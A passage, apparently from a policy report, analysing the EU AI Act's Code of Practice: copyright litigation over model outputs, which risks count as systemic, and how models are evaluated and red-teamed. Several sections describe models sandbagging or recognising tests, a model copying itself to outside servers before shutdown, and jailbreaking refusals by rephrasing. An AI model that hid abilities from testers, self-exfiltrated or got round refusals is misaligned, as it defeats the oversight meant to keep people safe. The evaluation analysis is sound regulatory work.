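Copyright is territorial, so if a company copies a French novel in a data centre in Texas, US law generally governs that copy, and US law has no equivalent of Article 4(3). Recital 106 of the AI Act nevertheless states that providers should comply with the copyright duty wherever they train their models, so that no company gains an advantage in the EU market by training in a country with weaker rules.

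Article 53(1)(c) applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, and the Code's crawling commitments make no exception for crawlers based abroad. A signatory that trains in Texas must therefore obey a French newspaper's robots.txt file, even though a recital cannot extend the directive to copying there. If it does not, the newspaper can complain to the signatory or the AI Office, but it may have no claim in a French court for the copying itself. This is one of the chapter's most useful effects, because it gives European opt-outs some force against companies that copy elsewhere.

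The law on cross-border copyright disputes may also change. In a dispute over an online edition of Anne Frank's manuscripts, an Advocate General appeared to focus on whether people in a country can access the material rather than whether the publisher aimed it at them. If the Court of Justice follows this approach, copyright may become easier to enforce, including against models trained outside the EU, according to The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*.

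### Song lyrics

GEMA, the German collecting society for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple requests. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. The judges found that the model contained the lyrics, because they could be extracted in recognisable form, and that this made them copies in the legal sense. They also held OpenAI, rather than the users who had asked for the lyrics, responsible for the outputs.

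The Munich court accepted that the mining exception can cover copies made to prepare and analyse training data. It did not accept that the exception covers works that remain in the finished model, since storing a song goes beyond extracting information from it. Szpunar's general approval of training therefore does not necessarily contradict its ruling.

A signatory could respond to such a ruling by adding a filter that blocks song lyrics. It would then have a good argument that it complies with Measure 1.4, which concerns outputs. But on the Munich court's reasoning, the model would still contain copies of the lyrics, so the provider would need a licence or a model that has not memorised them. The problem is worse for open models, because each download in the EU could make another copy. Training the model outside the EU would not help, because the model would still contain the copies when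 it was brought into the EU.

GEMA won again on 31 July 2026, against Suno, whose model generates music. The case involved six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5", and Suno admitted that it had used "Forever Young" in development. According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), the Munich court prohibited Suno from copying certain works or training on them without consent. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte* reported that Suno lost on most points. A model that only makes music probably does not count as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines, so the ruling matters more for copyright law than for the Code.

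### News articles in chatbot answers

*Like Company v Google* arose from a Hungarian news site's report that a singer wanted to introduce dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini for a summary, it described a special pool and its exact dimensions, none of which was in the article, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026). The publisher relies on a separate right that EU law gives press publishers over online uses of their publications.

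In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) advises the Court to decide only the questions about chatbot answers, because he considers those about training hypothetical. He discusses training anyway, but warns that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional. The Court may therefore leave the Munich court's question about memorisation unanswered.

According to Szpunar, when Gemini draws on an online article to answer a question, Google may infringe the publisher's right if Gemini gets around a paywall, or if the answer recognisably reproduces the article's form of expression to the point where the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still use the facts in the article. The provider is responsible if infringing uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. Rijo notes that the dolphin summary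 does not appear to meet this test for infringement, but that Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly license freely accessible articles.

The Copyright chapter leaves out most of what happens when a chatbot retrieves content to answer a question. Measure 1.3 covers crawling for mining and training, and the safeguards in Measure 1.4 cover only the reproduction of training content. A chatbot that looks up an article and paraphrases it too closely may infringe the publisher's right even if its developer never trained on the article. A filter that blocks only verbatim copying would not prevent this. As more people get their news from chatbots, this gap will probably matter more to publishers than the gap concerning training.

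| Case | Latest decision | Status | Assumption in the chapter that it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kneschke v LAION* | Hamburg higher regional court, December 2025: claim dismissed | Further appeal allowed | Crawlers need only read agreed technical signals |
| *GEMA v OpenAI* | Munich Regional Court, November 2025: largely for GEMA | Still under appeal on 31 July 2026 | Safeguards on outputs are enough |
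| *GEMA v Suno* | Munich Regional Court, July 2026: largely for GEMA | Not final when the court ruled | None directly, as the model is probably not general-purpose |
| *Like Company v Google* | Advocate General's opinion, November 2026 | Judgment pending | The main risk is copying for training |

### The European Parliament's position

In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI, based on a report by Axel Voss. Parliament wants EU copyright law to apply to every generative model on the EU market, wherever the provider trained it. It also calls for itemised information about the works providers used, fair payment for rightsholders, and a register of opt-outs at the EU Intellectual Property Office.

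Parliament wants courts to presume that a provider that does not meet its transparency duties used the protected works, unless it proves otherwise. This would help publishers such as Like Company, which could not show that Google had trained on its articles. Biga lists such a presumption among the major barriers to data access that the present opt-out system avoids. That objection is weaker if the presumption applies only to providers that fail to disclose their data, because they could avoid it by publishing the information.

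The resolution does not bind anyone, and it leaves the Code and Article 53 unchanged. The Commission would have to propose legislation.

### Does the chapter do too little or too much?

Rightsholders and model providers found it particularly hard to agree on this chapter, according to DAC Beachcroft's *The EU AI Act and General-Purpose AI Models*. Organisations representing authors, performers, publishers and producers rejected the result in July 2025 and argued that it did not meaningfully protect their rights.

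The complaint that the text became weaker is correct for bought datasets. The first draft asked signatories to do copyright due diligence before contracting for a dataset. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reduced this to reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawler that collected the data had followed robots.txt. The final Code contains no commitment to check bought datasets and only preserves the application of EU copyright law.

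The final text is firmer in other places. The third draft required only reasonable or best efforts to avoid piracy sites, comply with opt-out protocols other than robots.txt, and prevent infringing outputs. The final measures drop these qualifiers but limit which piracy sites and protocols they cover. The third draft also addressed models that memorise protected works and repeatedly reproduce them, while Measure 1.4 refers only to the outputs, a change that looks more important after the Munich ruling.

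The first review of the Code should restore the third draft's commitment on data bought from others, since otherwise a signatory has an incentive to buy data that it would not be allowed to crawl. Defenders of the final text can reply that rightsholders keep all their claims in court, and that a buyer often cannot verify how someone else collected billions of pages. The third draft already allowed for the difficulty of verification by requiring only reasonable efforts.

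Industry critics object that the chapter exceeds the Act, and xAI refused to sign it partly for this reason. Article 53(1)(c) mentions a policy and rights reservations, but not output filters or complaint procedures. However, the article requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law as a whole, and the words "in particular" make reservations the main example. Reproducing a song in an answer can infringe copyright, just as copying it for training can, so a policy that ignored outputs would be incomplete. The objection is stronger for the complaint procedure in Measure 1.5, because copyright law does not generally require companies to have one. The burden is fairly small, though, and a provider that objects to it can demonstrate compliance another way.

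The dispute over opt-out protocols is about cost. Wham (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, an article on the Computer & Communications Industry Association's policy blog, argues that the Commission should support international standardisation, and that mandating ineffective mechanisms would make AI development harder and more expensive. This justifies leaving impractical protocols off an agreed list, but it doesn't justify going without a list, because Article 4(3) already allows rightsholders to reserve their rights in any appropriate manner. Without a list, developers have to guess which of many signals a court will recognise, and authors can't be sure that crawlers will read the one they choose.

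## Which risks count as systemic

Unlike the duty to have a copyright policy, the duties in Article 55 apply only to providers of models with systemic risk. These providers must assess and limit systemic risks, which the Act defines in general terms. The Code adds four risks that signatories must always assess and a procedure for finding others.

### The conditions in Article 3(65)

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the definition of systemic risk, which the Omnibus did not change. The definition has three conditions, which Appendix 1.2.1 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter repeats as "essential characteristics".

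| Condition | What it excludes | Example of an excluded risk |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models | Risks that ordinary models pose to much the same degree | Junk email that any chatbot can write |
| It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society | Minor harms, and harms with no effect in the EU | A wrong answer that costs one customer €50 |
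| It can spread at scale across the value chain | Harm that stays within one product | A fault in one clinic's booking software |

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a very unlikely event can count if the harm would be great enough.

The word "specific" is the hardest to interpret. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish three readings that would produce very different lists of risks.

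| What has to be specific to the most advanced models | Large cyberattacks | Discrimination in recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of risk | Excluded, because older models can also help attackers | Excluded, because older models also discriminate |
| The level of risk | Included if the newest models make attacks much more likely or more harmful | Included only if the newest models make discrimination much more likely or more harmful |
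| Nothing, as long as the most advanced models also have the capability behind the risk | Included | Included |

Hacker and colleagues prefer the widest reading but conclude that, under the law, whether a risk is systemic depends on its level. This fits Article 3(2) and the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, according to which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. The Commission also assumes in its guidelines that only the most advanced models have high-impact capabilities. A definition based on the kind of risk would exclude cyberattacks, which recital 110 expressly names.

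Suppose attackers using older models have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing €10 billion of damage, and a new model raises the chance to 1 in 100. The expected damage rises from €10 million to €100 million a year, so the risk is specific to the new model. If the older models already gave attackers a 1 in 100 chance, the expected damage would be just as high, but the risk would not be systemic.

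The comparison also changes whenever a company releases a better model. A statement by the drafting chairs and vice-chairs, published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models in July 2025. All three companies have since released stronger ones. Read literally, the definition could mean that a risk from o3 stopped being systemic because a competitor released a stronger model, even though o3 was as dangerous as before.

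The condition about the EU market is easier to interpret. It probably reflects the Act's legal basis, which is the EU's power to regulate its internal market. The definition lists harm to fundamental rights as one of the ways a risk can affect the market, so the legislators can hardly have meant only economic effects. Hacker and colleagues also favour a broad reading, though they think the wording leaves some doubt.

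Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act builds uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it. This seems true of Article 3(65) on its own, and that uncertainty explains why the Code names some of the risks.

### The four specified risks

Measure 2.1 of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, gives two ways to identify systemic risks. One uses a fixed list of four "specified" risks in Appendix 1.4.

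| Specified risk | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Attacks or accidents, including when a model makes weapons much easier to develop or obtain, or much more harmful | A model guides someone without training through work that used to require an expert |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model copies itself to outside servers before its developer can switch it off |
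| Cyber offence | Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure | A model finds and exploits unknown flaws in the software of many power companies |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | A model holds millions of personalised conversations to mislead voters |

A signatory must assess all four risks and cannot drop one by arguing that it fails a condition in Article 3(65). A provider must therefore still assess them after competitors overtake its model, for as long as the law classifies the model as having systemic risk.

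Including a risk on the list does not mean that a particular model poses that risk. A signatory may well find after testing that its model gives almost no help with nuclear weapons.

### The search for other risks

The other route is a structured search for risks of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. Appendix 1.1 gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health or the environment, concentration of power, and child sexual abuse material.

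Appendix 1.3 then lists possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities (what a model can do, such as plan over long periods or evade human oversight), 10 propensities (what it tends to do, such as deceive or discriminate), and 13 other factors, mostly about how the provider releases the model and how people use it. These other factors include the number of users, the model's access to tools, and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

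Consider a company that wonders whether its chatbot makes people emotionally dependent on it. Under Measure 2.1, it would go through three steps.

1. It lists the risk, because public mental health is among the examples. It has to take into account its own monitoring, known incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel.
2. It analyses the risk's nature and sources. The number of users matters here, and so does the model's ability to persuade. Appendix 1.2.2 adds six characteristics that point towards systemic risk, such as harm that spreads quickly or is hard to reverse, but it doesn't specify how many a risk needs.
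3. It decides whether the risk meets the three essential conditions. With 100 million users, the impact could easily be significant. But companion apps built on older models can also make people dependent, so the company could conclude that the risk isn't specific to its model's advanced capabilities.

Another company with the same evidence could decide that its model's better memory and more convincing conversation raise the risk enough, and both companies would have followed the procedure. The main constraint is the chapter's recital (i), in which signatories recognise that they should interpret Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm.

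### Risk scenarios

Measure 2.2 requires signatories to develop "appropriate" scenarios for every systemic risk they identify by either route. The glossary defines these only as scenarios in which the risk might materialise. The measure does not specify how many scenarios a risk needs or what each should contain.

A useful scenario for cyber offence might describe a criminal gang with little technical skill that uses the model to find a flaw in software shared by 40 hospitals and write a program to exploit it, then locks the hospitals' patient records. This scenario specifies the attackers, what the model does for them, and the victims, whereas "Criminals use the model for hacking" would be too vague to test.

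When signatories test a model, they must bring out its abilities at least as well as the attackers in their chosen scenario could, so a company that imagines only amateurs can test less thoroughly than one that imagines professionals. A new model may also qualify for lighter treatment if, among other conditions, its provider foresees no scenario materially different from those for an earlier, safe model, which is easier to claim when the scenarios are vague.

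### What happened to discrimination in the drafts

According to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General Purpose AI*, the first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Discrimination counted only if it was both large-scale and illegal. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, objected to both limits (CDT, 2024). It argued that "large-scale" could lower the priority of discrimination against small minorities, even though the right to non-discrimination exists mainly to protect minorities. It objected to the legal limit because nobody yet knew how anti-discrimination law would apply to these models.

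The second draft, published a month after the first, separated the main systemic risks from "additional risks for consideration", which included fundamental rights. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination and privacy were both on the optional list, which CDT criticized in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). Hugging Face, which runs the largest platform for open models, commented on the same draft in *EU AI Act* and repeated its first-round concerns about the selected risks.

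The final Code no longer has an optional list. Signatories must look for risks under five types of harm, including harm to fundamental rights, and must draw upon examples that include discrimination. This is somewhat firmer than the third draft, because a signatory now has to consider discrimination, though it may still decide that the risk is not systemic. Automated AI research is also no longer listed separately. It is now a capability in Appendix 1.3, and the description of loss of control mentions models that autonomously create or improve other models.

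### Does the Code favour catastrophes over everyday harms?

Hacker and colleagues write of a "fundamental rights gap" in the Code. The complaint depends on several claims:

1. The Act does not rank types of harm. Article 3(65) lists fundamental rights alongside health and security, and recital 110 names discrimination and privacy as well as weapons and cyberattacks.
2. Signatories must always assess four risks, and only one of these, harmful manipulation, mentions fundamental rights.
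3. Each signatory judges for itself whether any other risk is systemic.
4. Every risk it identifies requires more scenarios, tests and usually external evaluators, so it has a reason to identify as few as possible.
5. Signatories will therefore tend to neglect harms that people already experience, and the Code will in practice create a ranking that the Act does not contain.

The chairs have a legal reply to the first claim. In their statement, they called specificity to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition of systemic risk. They had drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and they asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They did not mention discrimination, but their reading implies that a new model's bias, though serious, is not a systemic risk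 if an older model rejects women's job applications just as often.

This reply is correct for much ordinary bias, but it doesn't fully explain the final list, because harmful manipulation has the same difficulty. Older models can also write personalised propaganda, yet the Code doesn't leave signatories to decide whether the newest models have made manipulation worse. Appendix 1.4 also cites international approaches as a basis for the four risks, but recital 110 lists bias and discrimination among the risks those approaches have identified.

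Discrimination could meet the definition too. When thousands of employers use one leading model to screen applicants, its bias can shut a person out of most jobs in a sector. Hacker and colleagues describe how biased outputs could spread in this way through recruitment, lending and content moderation. More capable models will probably handle more of these decisions without human review, which would raise the risk even if the bias in each decision stayed the same.

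Defenders of the Code can point to other rules on discrimination, such as those for high-risk recruitment tools, but these rules will not apply until December 2027, and the companies that build such tools usually cannot retrain the underlying model.

The claim about incentives is a prediction, and most of the evidence for or against it is in the reports that signatories send to the AI Office. The Office can also influence the outcome simply by sending signatories information about discrimination by advanced models, which Measure 2.1 requires them to take into account.

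On balance, the critics are right about the Code's emphasis, but the chairs are right that the Act does not make every widespread harm a systemic risk. The first review could address the complaint without extending the list of four systemic risks by requiring signatories to explain in writing why they reject each example in Appendix 1.1 that they leave out. A company with good evidence that its model adds little to a risk would need to write only a paragraph.

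### A biology model that may not be general-purpose

ESM3 is a family of AI models for proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest, which lets researchers design proteins that do not exist in nature. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compared its abilities with the seven steps needed to carry out a biological attack. They judged that it could make four of the steps easier, including design and weaponisation. Their judgements are qualitative, and they did not test them in experiments. Other researchers doubt that today's biological tools add much to the danger.

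Article 3(65) covers only risks from general-purpose models, so if ESM3 is not one, its risks are not systemic under the Act, however severe they are. The Act requires "significant generality" but does not specify whether a wide range of tasks within biology is enough. The Commission's guidelines suggest it is not. Their indicative test requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text, and their examples of models outside the definition include one trained specifically to model physical systems.

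The versions of ESM3 also differ greatly in size. The largest has 98 billion parameters and took about 10²⁴ operations to train. That figure fits only the largest version, although Qureshi and colleagues give it for the smallest. The small version, which anyone can download, has 1.4 billion parameters. It would need about 12 trillion tokens of training to reach the guidelines' threshold of 10²³ operations, and the training data contained 771 billion. The version that is hardest to control is therefore probably the furthest from meeting the compute test.

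Even the largest version was trained with fewer than the 10²⁵ operations at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities, so it would count as a model with systemic risk only if the Commission designated it. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. This suggests that the legislators had such models in mind, but the Commission can designate only models that are already general-purpose.

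Qureshi and colleagues recommend that the Commission read "generality" more widely, designate ESM3, and revise its guidelines to match. A provider could challenge the designation in court by quoting the Commission's own guidelines. Their alternative is to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. This would take longer but give the Commission a much firmer basis for designating such models.

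For now, the Code applies to ESM3 only indirectly. If a signatory's language model can operate a protein model as a tool, the signatory has to consider this when it assesses biological risk, because Appendix 1.3.3 lists access to other AI models as a source of risk. The Code does not cover direct use of ESM3.

### Teams of AI agents

Suppose three banks use trading agents built on models from three different companies. The agents all sell in response to the same false report, and each responds to the others' sales by selling more. Together they cause a crash that none of the models would have caused alone.

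The Code mentions this kind of risk several times. Appendix 1.3 lists collusion between models, failures of coordination and interactions with other AI systems as possible sources. But Commitment 2 covers systemic risks "stemming from the model", and each of the three companies could plausibly say that the crash stemmed from the combination. The value chain condition also fits poorly. As Hacker and colleagues note, it concerns risks that pass from a model into the products built on it, but the panic in this example spreads from one product to another.

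A company can test whether its own agents collude by running a hundred copies of its model together. Agents from several companies are harder to test, because each company fully controls only its own model. The Code's recital (e) acknowledges the benefits of sharing evaluation methods, but Commitment 2 does not require companies to search for risks jointly. Gardhouse and colleagues add that a model's provider cannot foresee every risk that arises once customers connect the model to their own tools and data.

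In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary, but explains that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it designates models with systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* that Commissioner Virkkunen saw agents mainly as AI systems. This makes sense for a single agent, which someone has built and configured for a purpose. But nobody is the provider of the three banks' agents taken together, so the AI Office may have to look for such risks itself. It receives reports from many providers and can compare them.

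### Mass production of intimate images

Some image models can turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic nude. Grok, xAI's model, produced such images in large numbers on the social network X without the consent of the people in them. The harm to the victims is severe, and a large platform can spread the images quickly.

Appendix 1.1 lists non-consensual intimate images among its examples of risks. xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to include these images when it searches for systemic risks. It could then try to exclude them on the ground of specificity because, as Hacker and colleagues point out, much smaller image models can make the same images. xAI might lose that argument if Grok's quality, speed and place on X made the abuse much more common. The maker of a small "nudification" app does not need the argument, because Article 55 does not apply to its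 model.

The legislators dealt with the problem separately. The published Omnibus adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the Act, on AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A company may not market a system whose purpose is to make such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produces it without significant technical modification.

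Neither prohibition depends on how advanced the underlying model is. This suits the harm much better than Article 55 does, because victims suffer just as much when the image comes from an old model. However, the prohibitions apply to finished systems, so a developer that publishes only the weights of an image model, without an app, may fall outside them. The ban would then apply only to whoever turns the model into a working system.

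## Model evaluation and adversarial testing

Once a signatory has identified a systemic risk, it must determine how much its model adds to that risk, and most of the evidence comes from tests. Article 55(1)(a) requires standardised evaluation and adversarial testing but does not specify the methods. The Code's Safety and Security chapter describes what makes a good test in Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3.

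Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations of what the model can do, what it tends to do and what effects it has. It gives examples of methods and lets the signatory choose, as long as the methods suit the model and the risk.

| Method | What the testers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets and other benchmarks | Score the model on a fixed set of questions or tasks | Multiple-choice questions about laboratory work |
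| Task-based evaluation | Give the model tools and a goal | Find a planted flaw in a program |
| Red-teaming | Try to make the model misbehave, and adapt to its answers | Rephrase a refused request until the model complies |
| Human uplift study | Compare people who use the model with people who do not | Novices plan a laboratory procedure, half of them with the model's help |
| Model organism | Train a model to have a bad trait, then study it | Check whether a test detects an ability that the model has learned to hide |
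| Proxy evaluation | Replace classified material with something similar but harmless | Test skills related to nuclear weapons without using secret designs |

Part of the testing must be open-ended, with no fixed script, because a prepared list of questions reveals only the problems its writers thought of.

These requirements apply to the full assessment before release and to any later ones. Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute. The lighter tests do not have to meet Appendix 3, but their results help determine whether the signatory needs to investigate further.

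### What makes a test rigorous

Appendix 3.1 requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Suppose a company tests whether its model can find software flaws by giving it 50 small programs, each with one planted flaw.

The test has internal validity if the score is accurate for those 50 programs. If the programs and their solutions were in the training data, a high score may reflect only memorization. If a bug in the testing software stopped the model halfway through each task, the score is too low. The Code's glossary suggests precautions such as using large enough samples, keeping test material out of the training data, repeating the test under different conditions, and reading the records of what the model did.

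An evaluation has external validity if its score is a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A model that finds planted flaws in short programs may fail to break into a power company's network, which has millions of lines of code and staff watching for intruders. A signatory can show external validity by documenting how the test differs from real conditions and varying the test environment.

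A test is reproducible if other people can repeat it with the same data, code and conditions and get consistent results. An expert may learn a lot by talking with the model, but nobody can check the findings without a record of the prompts. Signatories can have an independent party repeat the test, or securely give the AI Office the data and code.

Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility are difficult to achieve together. Publishing a test makes it easier to reproduce, but its questions can then end up in the next model's training data. Realistic tests that involve human participants or run for days are expensive to repeat. Appendix 3.1 doesn't specify how signatories should balance these aims.

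### What no successes in 50 attempts shows

The glossary mentions sample size and statistical power but gives no figures. The number of attempts matters most when a model never succeeds, because a company may then want to report that the model "cannot" do the task.

Suppose a model fails a task 50 times out of 50. If its true success rate is p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰. To find the highest success rate that the result does not rule out at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

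(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

If 50 adversarial attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 6%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. A common shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide three by the number of attempts, which gives 3/50, or 6%. With 300 failed attempts, the limit falls to about 1%.

| Attempts without a success | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 100 further attempts at that rate |
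|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

If a model fails a task 50 times in a company's test, the company still cannot conclude that the model is unable to do it. This matters most when attackers can easily retry and immediately recognise a success, for example by running a program to see whether it breaks into a computer. A 1% success rate is much less useful to them if each attempt takes weeks of laboratory work.

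The calculation accounts only for chance. Three hundred attempts on one program are weak evidence about other programs, so 300 different programs would be a better test. More attempts also don't help if the testers used the model badly. The Code could require signatories to report this upper limit beside every result of zero, which would take them almost no effort.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is the technical work of bringing out a model's full abilities. Testers can give the model more computing time, better instructions, tools such as a web browser, or further training on similar tasks. They can also write software, known as scaffolding, that breaks a long task into steps and feeds the results back to the model. Even just repeating attempts makes a large difference. A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five.

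Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation and sets two minimum levels.

- **Relevant misusers:** testers must at least match the attackers in the signatory's risk scenario. If a criminal gang could fine-tune the model and connect it to hacking tools, the testers have to do so too.
- **Expected use:** the test must match the way people will use the model. If the company plans to sell it inside a programming tool with internet access, a test without internet access is not enough. The company must also consider known uses of similar models, unless it can exclude them for its own.

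Even a company whose scenario involves only amateurs has to use state-of-the-art elicitation, which limits how much it gains from an undemanding scenario.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, compared this appendix with the practices of eight companies, not all of them signatories. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible limits on how long the model could work in cyber tests. For some weapons-related tests, it also reported whether the model succeeded at least once in five attempts.

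### Models that recognise a test

A low score can also come from the model's own behaviour. Some advanced models can detect that they are being tested. Such a model might perform badly on purpose to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in ordinary use. The Code's glossary treats detecting an evaluation and underperforming as a form of deception, and Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to minimise this risk.

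*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, raised this problem about Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed low rates of deception, but it was hard to tell whether it was behaving well or was aware of being tested.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, repeating the test 300 times only shows how it behaves in tests it recognises. The glossary suggests reading the model's written reasoning and using techniques that measure or reduce its ability to evade oversight. More realistic test environments also help. But the appendix doesn't specify what a signatory should do if the model still recognises the test, beyond the general duty to allow for uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

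### Testing abilities and testing safeguards

A model that refuses to help with an attack may still contain the knowledge needed to carry it out. Signatories therefore have to measure both the model's abilities and the strength of its safeguards, which requires different versions of the model.

| | Test of abilities | Test of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The one with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version that has not learned to refuse | The one that users will get |
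| Testers' aim | Bring out the best performance | Get past refusals and filters |
| Meaning of a low score | The model may lack the ability | The safeguards may work |
| Common mistake | Counting refusals as inability | Trying only direct requests |

Suppose the helpful-only version of a model, which doesn't refuse requests, completes 60 of 100 dangerous tasks. The released version completes 2 when testers ask directly, and 35 after specialists have attacked its safeguards for a week. If the company reported only the 2, the model would look almost harmless. The 35 is a better guide to what a determined attacker could get from it. If the company publishes the weights, the 60 may be more realistic, because attackers can remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

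Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test their safeguards under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) and fine-tuning attacks. Testers must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has already got around them, and how likely they are to become less effective. The more a decision to release depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the signatory has to test it.

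### Staff, access and time

Under Appendix 3.4, testing teams need technical skill and knowledge of the risk, so a team that tests for biological risks should include someone who knows biology. The appendix gives three examples of suitable qualifications: a relevant doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having developed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or three years' work in the field.

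Evaluation teams must get adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal calculations and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Teams also need relevant information about training data and earlier results, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can fix bugs that lower the model's score.

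The appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, although Charnock and colleagues describe it as a requirement. They found that external evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers with so little time mostly have to reuse existing tests and can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed.

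The Code does not define how much access is appropriate for external evaluators, so Charnock and colleagues also propose three levels. The lowest lets evaluators send prompts and read the answers, possibly from a version without refusals. The middle level adds fine-tuning and a limited view of the model's internal workings, and the highest gives full access to those workings. They think the lowest level may suit a minor update or a low-risk model, and the highest may suit a model with a sudden jump in abilities.

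Deeper access creates security risks. An evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word may be able to work out parts of the model's design. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or by having evaluators work on site. A longer test can also delay a release, or leave evaluators with an outdated version if the developer keeps changing the model. These are reasons to plan the testing early, but a week is still too short to test a new kind of model.

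### Independent external evaluators

Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to testing by their own staff. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and good information security. Evaluators who need confidential information must agree to protect it. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission.

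The Code defines an evaluator as independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and reaches its conclusions freely. A normal fee probably does not make an evaluator dependent, since otherwise signatories could hire almost no one. But the Code does not limit the share of income an evaluator may earn from one developer, and a firm that earns 70% of its income from one developer would find it hard to report unfavourable results to that developer.

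Under one of two exceptions, a signatory may skip external evaluation if it cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The signatory must have no reason to expect materially different risk scenarios. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk. There must also be no known difference between the models that could materially increase the risk.

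The reference model can be one the signatory has already fully assessed and reported to the AI Office. It can also be any model released before the chapter's publication in July 2025, if the signatory knows enough about it and has no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable. An older model can therefore serve as the reference even if nobody tested it to the Code's standard. This exception makes sense for small updates, but it relies heavily on benchmarks, which cover some risks poorly.

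### Monitoring and outside researchers after release

Under Measure 3.5, signatories must keep monitoring a model after its release to check whether a risk may have become unacceptable. The suggested methods include collecting user feedback, paying people who report flaws, and watching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. A signatory that builds the model into its own products must also monitor it there.

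Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. This includes access to the versions' chains of thought where available. Signatories must publish the criteria for choosing these evaluators. The only exception is for similarly safe or safer models. A signatory that found no evaluator before release must therefore still provide this access afterwards.

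The measure protects researchers from legal and technical retaliation, so a signatory may not sue them or close their accounts because of what they test or publish. It may not train its models on their prompts or the resulting answers without permission. In return, researchers must not

- deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
- deliberately access or use confidential user data unlawfully;
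- use their access for activities that seriously endanger the public;
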